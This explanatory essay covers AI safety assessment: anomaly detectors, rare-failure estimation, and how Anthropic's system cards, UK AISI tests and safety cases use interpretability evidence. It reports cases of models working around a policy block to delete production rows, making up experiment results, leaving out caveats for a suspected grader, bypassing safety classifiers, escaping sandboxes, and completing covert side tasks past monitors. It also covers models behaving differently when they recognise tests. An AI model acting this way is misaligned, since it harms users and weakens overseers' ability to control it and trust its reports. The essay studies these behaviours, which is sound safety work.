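where μ is the average of the trusted examples and Σ describes how their measurements vary together. Suppose there are only two measurements, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5. Both points contain ordinary values, but the second combines them in an unusual way. A detector can thus notice some suspicious combinations without a list of harmful ones.

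The researchers tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. They fitted it only to easy questions because, in practice, people may lack trusted answers to hard ones. This makes the task more difficult because hard questions may look unusual to the detector even when the model answers them honestly.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of measurement and scoring rule in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

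The difficulty may come partly from the choice of measurements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that anomaly detection may not need detailed descriptions of mechanisms, but does need a sound way to tell mechanisms apart. Current dictionaries identify which latents are active, but the mechanisms are in the model's weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead uses influence functions, which estimate how far the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters.

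Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times in a billion uses, and a detector flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of normal outputs. It would flag 900 failures and about a million normal outputs, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. People could investigate the alarms or block all the flagged outputs, but the detector would still miss 100 failures.

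The method also requires a trusted set that doesn't contain the mechanism people want to detect. If a model flatters users in the trusted conversations, flattery will look normal. A harmful output may also come from familiar mechanisms working in a familiar way, as when a model applies its ordinary knowledge of chemistry to a dangerous request. Anomaly detection can therefore provide evidence that an output is unusual, but it can't establish that every output it accepts is safe.

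### Estimating failures that no test has found

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model will produce a specified output, even one too rare to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in small transformers. They specified the input distribution exactly and used rare tokens as stand-ins for harmful outputs. The task was to estimate how often the model would give one of these tokens the highest score.

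One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more common the search makes them. Suppose the search makes all such inputs 10,000 times more common than usual, and 5% of the inputs it generates produce the token. The estimated probability on ordinary inputs is then 0.05 divided by 10,000, or 5 in a million.

Other methods extrapolate from the model's activations. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records activations and rescales them to remove correlations. It splits each one into a part along a direction associated with the target token and a part containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 recorded activations provide 100 million combinations. QLD estimates the token's probability as the share of combinations that would produce it. This method can estimate a small probability without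 finding any input that causes the failure, but it treats the two parts as independent. If one part occurs only in computer code and the other only in poetry, QLD will include a combination that never occurs in the model.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and that both did better than random sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unavailable in practice. Importance sampling also often found no suitable inputs for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as exactly zero, which could be a dangerous mistake in a safety assessment.

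Parulekar and Liu developed a method that estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, creates variations of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 million. The method avoids QLD's assumption of independence, but it depends on a fitted distribution of activations, which may be inaccurate for the unusual activations that matter most.

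They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD, although its estimate would not be a guaranteed upper bound.

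The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of a catastrophe without testing the model on particular inputs. This could help with the model that waits until 2032, because researchers would not have to write a prompt that the model would treat as coming from 2032. But they would still have to specify which inputs the model might receive and provide a reliable test for whether an output is catastrophic. A subtle security flaw is much harder to recognise than a single token.

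An accurate estimate of the failure rate would provide some protection if the inputs later changed. If no input becomes more than 1,000 times as common as before, the failure rate can rise at most 1,000-fold. A model with a failure rate of 1 in a billion would then fail at most 1 in a million times. For a model known only to have passed a million random tests, the bound would be 3 in 1,000. However, this bound doesn't cover inputs that were impossible under the original distribution, so an estimate based only on prompts from before 2032 would not show what the model does in 2032.

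## How interpretability evidence is used in safety assessments

Developers release large models without a complete catalogue of their parts or a reliable estimate of their rarest failures, but they can still use partial evidence from inside a model alongside tests of its behaviour. Some of the most detailed public examples are in Anthropic's system cards, where the company describes its tests of each new model.

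### From latents to written descriptions

In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and in June Anthropic used interpretability to conclude that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

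Anthropic also used a newer tool for Mythos 5, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It takes the model's activation at one token and produces a short description of it in ordinary language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, explains how the company applied this to many transcripts:

1. Behavioural monitors flagged transcripts that looked concerning.
2. An investigator based on Claude read each transcript together with the NLA's descriptions. It looked for places where they contradicted the model's stated reasoning or contained more than the model had expressed.
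3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns.
4. People reviewed the results.

An NLA has no fixed list of latents, so it might describe something that nobody has catalogued. But a short description is unlikely to capture everything in an activation, and what it omits is harder to measure than an SAE's error e, which researchers can calculate. Anthropic's account of the Opus 5 analysis includes no comparable figure for how much the descriptions leave out.

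The analysis produced six patterns. In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that several overlapping rules applied to a receipt, so adding the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. The NLA's descriptions of the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

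In another example, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a production table. The model considered handing the task back to the user, then used a workaround. The NLA's descriptions from just before the model acted suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, but the transcript contained no approval. This information could help developers choose a remedy, because a model that wrongly believes it has permission may need different training from one that knowingly ignores a refusal.

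Some descriptions were harder to interpret. When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own future sessions, the NLA repeatedly produced the term "self-preservation". The wording was descriptive and third-person, and did not express a wish to survive. Anthropic did not consider this concerning in itself but thought it worth monitoring.

### Ten patterns in Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, repeated the analysis in September and listed ten patterns.

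| What the model does | What the NLA's descriptions suggest |
|---|---|
| Leaves a caveat out of its answer | It represents the caveat as important |
| Complies with a request in a test of refusals | It recognises the test and considers the situation fake |
| Takes an unauthorised action | It considers the situation fake and the opportunity deliberate |
| Behaves well and never mentions a test | It believes that it is being evaluated |
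| Works as if someone were checking the result | It represents a hidden test or grader |
| Reasons at length about whether to do something harmful | It had already decided to do it |
| Answers questions about its inner states | It treats the answers as a rehearsed performance |
| Takes a consequential action that nobody requested | It represents the user as having approved |
| Makes something up | It represents the content as invented |
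| Breaks a rule and describes this as routine | It represents the action as wrong or forbidden |

In the clearest example, Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second won decisively "in my runs". The model had no tools for running code, so the transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model was inventing the experiment, which is evidence that it did not simply make a mistake.

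Anthropic concluded that the ten patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. This conclusion covers only what the investigation found and does not rule out other hidden motives.

### What the descriptions can prove

An NLA's description could be accurate about a conversation but wrong about how the model represents it. In one test, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with someone who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for this person and kept recommending a therapist. The NLA's description of the exchange was "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", although nobody had mentioned an evaluation.

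The model may have treated the conversation as a test. But an activation also contains information about the preceding text, which might seem artificial to a well-informed reader. The NLA could therefore describe the conversation as artificial even if the model never used that idea. Some independent evidence supports the first explanation, because the model's visible reasoning much later discussed whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test.

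The problem is the same as with SAE latents, which are only candidate features until an intervention shows that the model uses them. Anthropic's accounts of the patterns in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not include such interventions. Researchers could, for example, suppress the supposed representation of a grader during the expense task and check whether the model then mentions the overlap.

Anthropic did a related experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. When it suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model. Suppressing one representation may also disturb others, so the increase does not precisely measure how the model would behave if it believed a situation was real. The result is still stronger evidence than a description alone, because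 the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed.

Anthropic also does not state what share of the transcripts contained each pattern, so readers can't tell whether fabrication awareness, for instance, appeared in two transcripts or in thousands. To judge how much risk a pattern poses, readers need to know how often it occurs and in what circumstances.

### What the analysis could miss

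Anthropic discloses two important limits on the Mythos 5.1 analysis. The analysis used only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitors had flagged, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Opus 5's activations also came from an earlier snapshot.

Choosing transcripts by behaviour makes sense for explaining known incidents, but it is less suitable for finding a motive that the model successfully hides. Suppose the monitors flag 20% of the transcripts in which a hidden motive is active, and the investigator recognises it in 90% of those. The process then finds 18% of the cases. Even a perfect NLA would raise this to only 20%, because the other transcripts never reach the investigator. A random sample of unflagged transcripts would help researchers estimate what the monitors miss.

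Using an early snapshot weakens any conclusion that the released model lacks a problem. Later training might remove problems found in the snapshot or create new ones. Testing the final version as well would address this.

Another difficulty is that Claude models investigate other Claude models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 judged unacceptable behaviour slightly more leniently when told that another instance of Claude had produced it. The difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, so favouritism is probably not a serious problem. Shared blind spots could matter more, because if both models treat something as unremarkable, the investigator may not report it, and people who review its findings will not see the omission.

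An audit with a known answer could measure what interpretability methods miss. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Comparing teams with and without access to the model's activations would show how much internal evidence helped. However, an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

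The number of test models also matters. If auditors found the hidden objective in all of 10 independently chosen models, the 95% lower confidence bound on their success rate would be only 74%, because auditors with a 74% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 10 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To establish a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level, they would need 59 successes in a row, each on a separately trained model rather than on new prompts for the same one.

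### What changed the risk rating

Evidence from the model's internals was only a small part of Anthropic's assessment. Its automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 investigations, each usually containing many conversations. The company also monitored its own employees' use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model did things such as working around safety classifiers, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in this monitoring.

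In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low for Mythos 5. (The card's summary first gave the rating as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected later that month.) It gave Opus 5 the same rating in July. It raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. That behaviour was outside the NLA analysis, and the company did not attribute the change to any of the ten patterns.

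Behavioural evidence may become less dependable as models improve. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

According to the card for Opus 5, if a model became too good at acting stealthily, Anthropic could no longer trust behavioural evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not reached that point. In one set of 24 tasks, Opus 5 was told to complete a harmful side task as well as the main one. When a monitor could read its reasoning, the model succeeded without raising enough suspicion to be flagged about 4–5% of the time. In a second test, set in realistic software environments, the rate was below 1%.

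If stealth rates rose much further, assessments would have to rely more on internal evidence. The unexplained remainder would then matter most, because there would be less behavioural evidence to support a failure to find a hidden motive.

### Models that recognise tests

Internal evidence could be especially useful for judging whether a model that behaves well in a test is likely to keep doing so afterwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 for attempts to compromise AI safety research. In some tests, the institute gave the model the beginning of a task in which it had already started to compromise the research, and recorded whether it actively continued. Separately, the institute asked models to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions, presented in pairs so that guessing would be right half the time.

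| Model | Told real from synthetic data | Continued compromising research |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 behaved best and was also best at recognising artificial data. Its 0.1% rate represents two cases out of 1,482. If these were independent random trials, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.4%, but that bound means little if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. A hypothetical model that recognised 95% of tests, behaved perfectly in all of them and sabotaged research in 2% of other cases would also score 0.1%, though its rate in real use would be 2%.

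There is no evidence that Opus 5 does this, and its ability to distinguish the data when asked does not mean it does so spontaneously. It mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.8% of the runs that began with compromised research. However, UK AISI pointed out that models may act on such a suspicion without stating it, and that there is some evidence they can. This is consistent with patterns found by the NLA, such as good conduct with unspoken awareness of an evaluation.

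UK AISI described the limits of its tests as substantial, noting that it had examined only a limited range of scenarios for research sabotage and no other route to harm. A similar statement about the NLA analysis would also need to include how often the method detects a problem known to be present.

Later in September, after the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at low. On 9 November, the company released two more versions of its most capable model, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

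Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved better than its predecessors in one test but was also more suspicious of tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

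Both versions of the new model expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It again assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, citing evidence from interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests.

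Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating for misalignment, but objected that Anthropic reaches such ratings by gathering a lot of data and then making a judgement without a clear rule. On biological weapons, he wanted to know what higher score would have triggered the next threshold. Anthropic's accounts of the NLA results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 similarly do not specify what finding, or how many serious findings, would have changed the rating.

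### What a safety case would require

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to connect the evidence to a conclusion more explicitly than a collection of test results does. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

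In its sketches of safety cases for AI, Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It still proposed that a safety case give a clear and checkable argument, ideally that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit. By this standard, a list of features would be only one piece of evidence.

UK AISI has outlined two uses for interpretability in these arguments. Researchers could use it only to detect misalignment, and measure the detector's accuracy using other evidence or a red team, a group that deliberately looks for ways to make a system or safeguard fail. Alternatively, developers could use interpretability to remove the misalignment they find.

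For detection, the earlier calculation about a deception circuit applies, with the detector's success rate in place of coverage. Suppose there was again a 10% chance beforehand, this time that a model was misaligned, and a detector that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the only evidence for the detector is 10 successes on 10 test models, its detection rate might be as low as 74%. The remaining chance of misalignment would then be

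(0.1 × 0.26) / (0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9) = 2.8%

With 59 successes out of 59, the figure would be about 0.6%. Neither calculation requires a complete catalogue, but both assume that the test models resemble the one being assessed and that the initial 10% is reasonable, which would be hard to justify for a new kind of model.

It is harder to verify that misalignment has been removed, because training a model against a detector may only move the harmful computation to where the detector can't find it. To check this, developers would need a second method that played no part in the training, or a held-out set of tests.

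Other safety cases would rely mainly on behavioural evaluations. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) discusses this approach for AI systems that covertly pursue misaligned goals and hide their capabilities and objectives. Researchers from UK AISI, the AI evaluation organisation METR, Redwood Research and UC Berkeley contributed to it. UK AISI began work with Apollo Research on interpretability-based evaluations, which could provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot.

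None of these approaches treats a catalogue as sufficient evidence of safety. UK AISI's outline requires separate support for a detector's accuracy, and it warned that safety-case sketches from 2024 should not inspire high confidence. Anthropic's cards combine internal evidence with behavioural tests and monitoring. They do not attempt enumerative safety.

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which uses proxy tasks to develop safety interventions. An incomplete catalogue is a more serious problem for the ambitious approach, which needs to explain close to 100% of a model but could eventually support claims about problems that nobody thought to plant. Pragmatic researchers can test whether an NLA helps auditors find planted objectives without knowing how much of the model it explains.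 Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.
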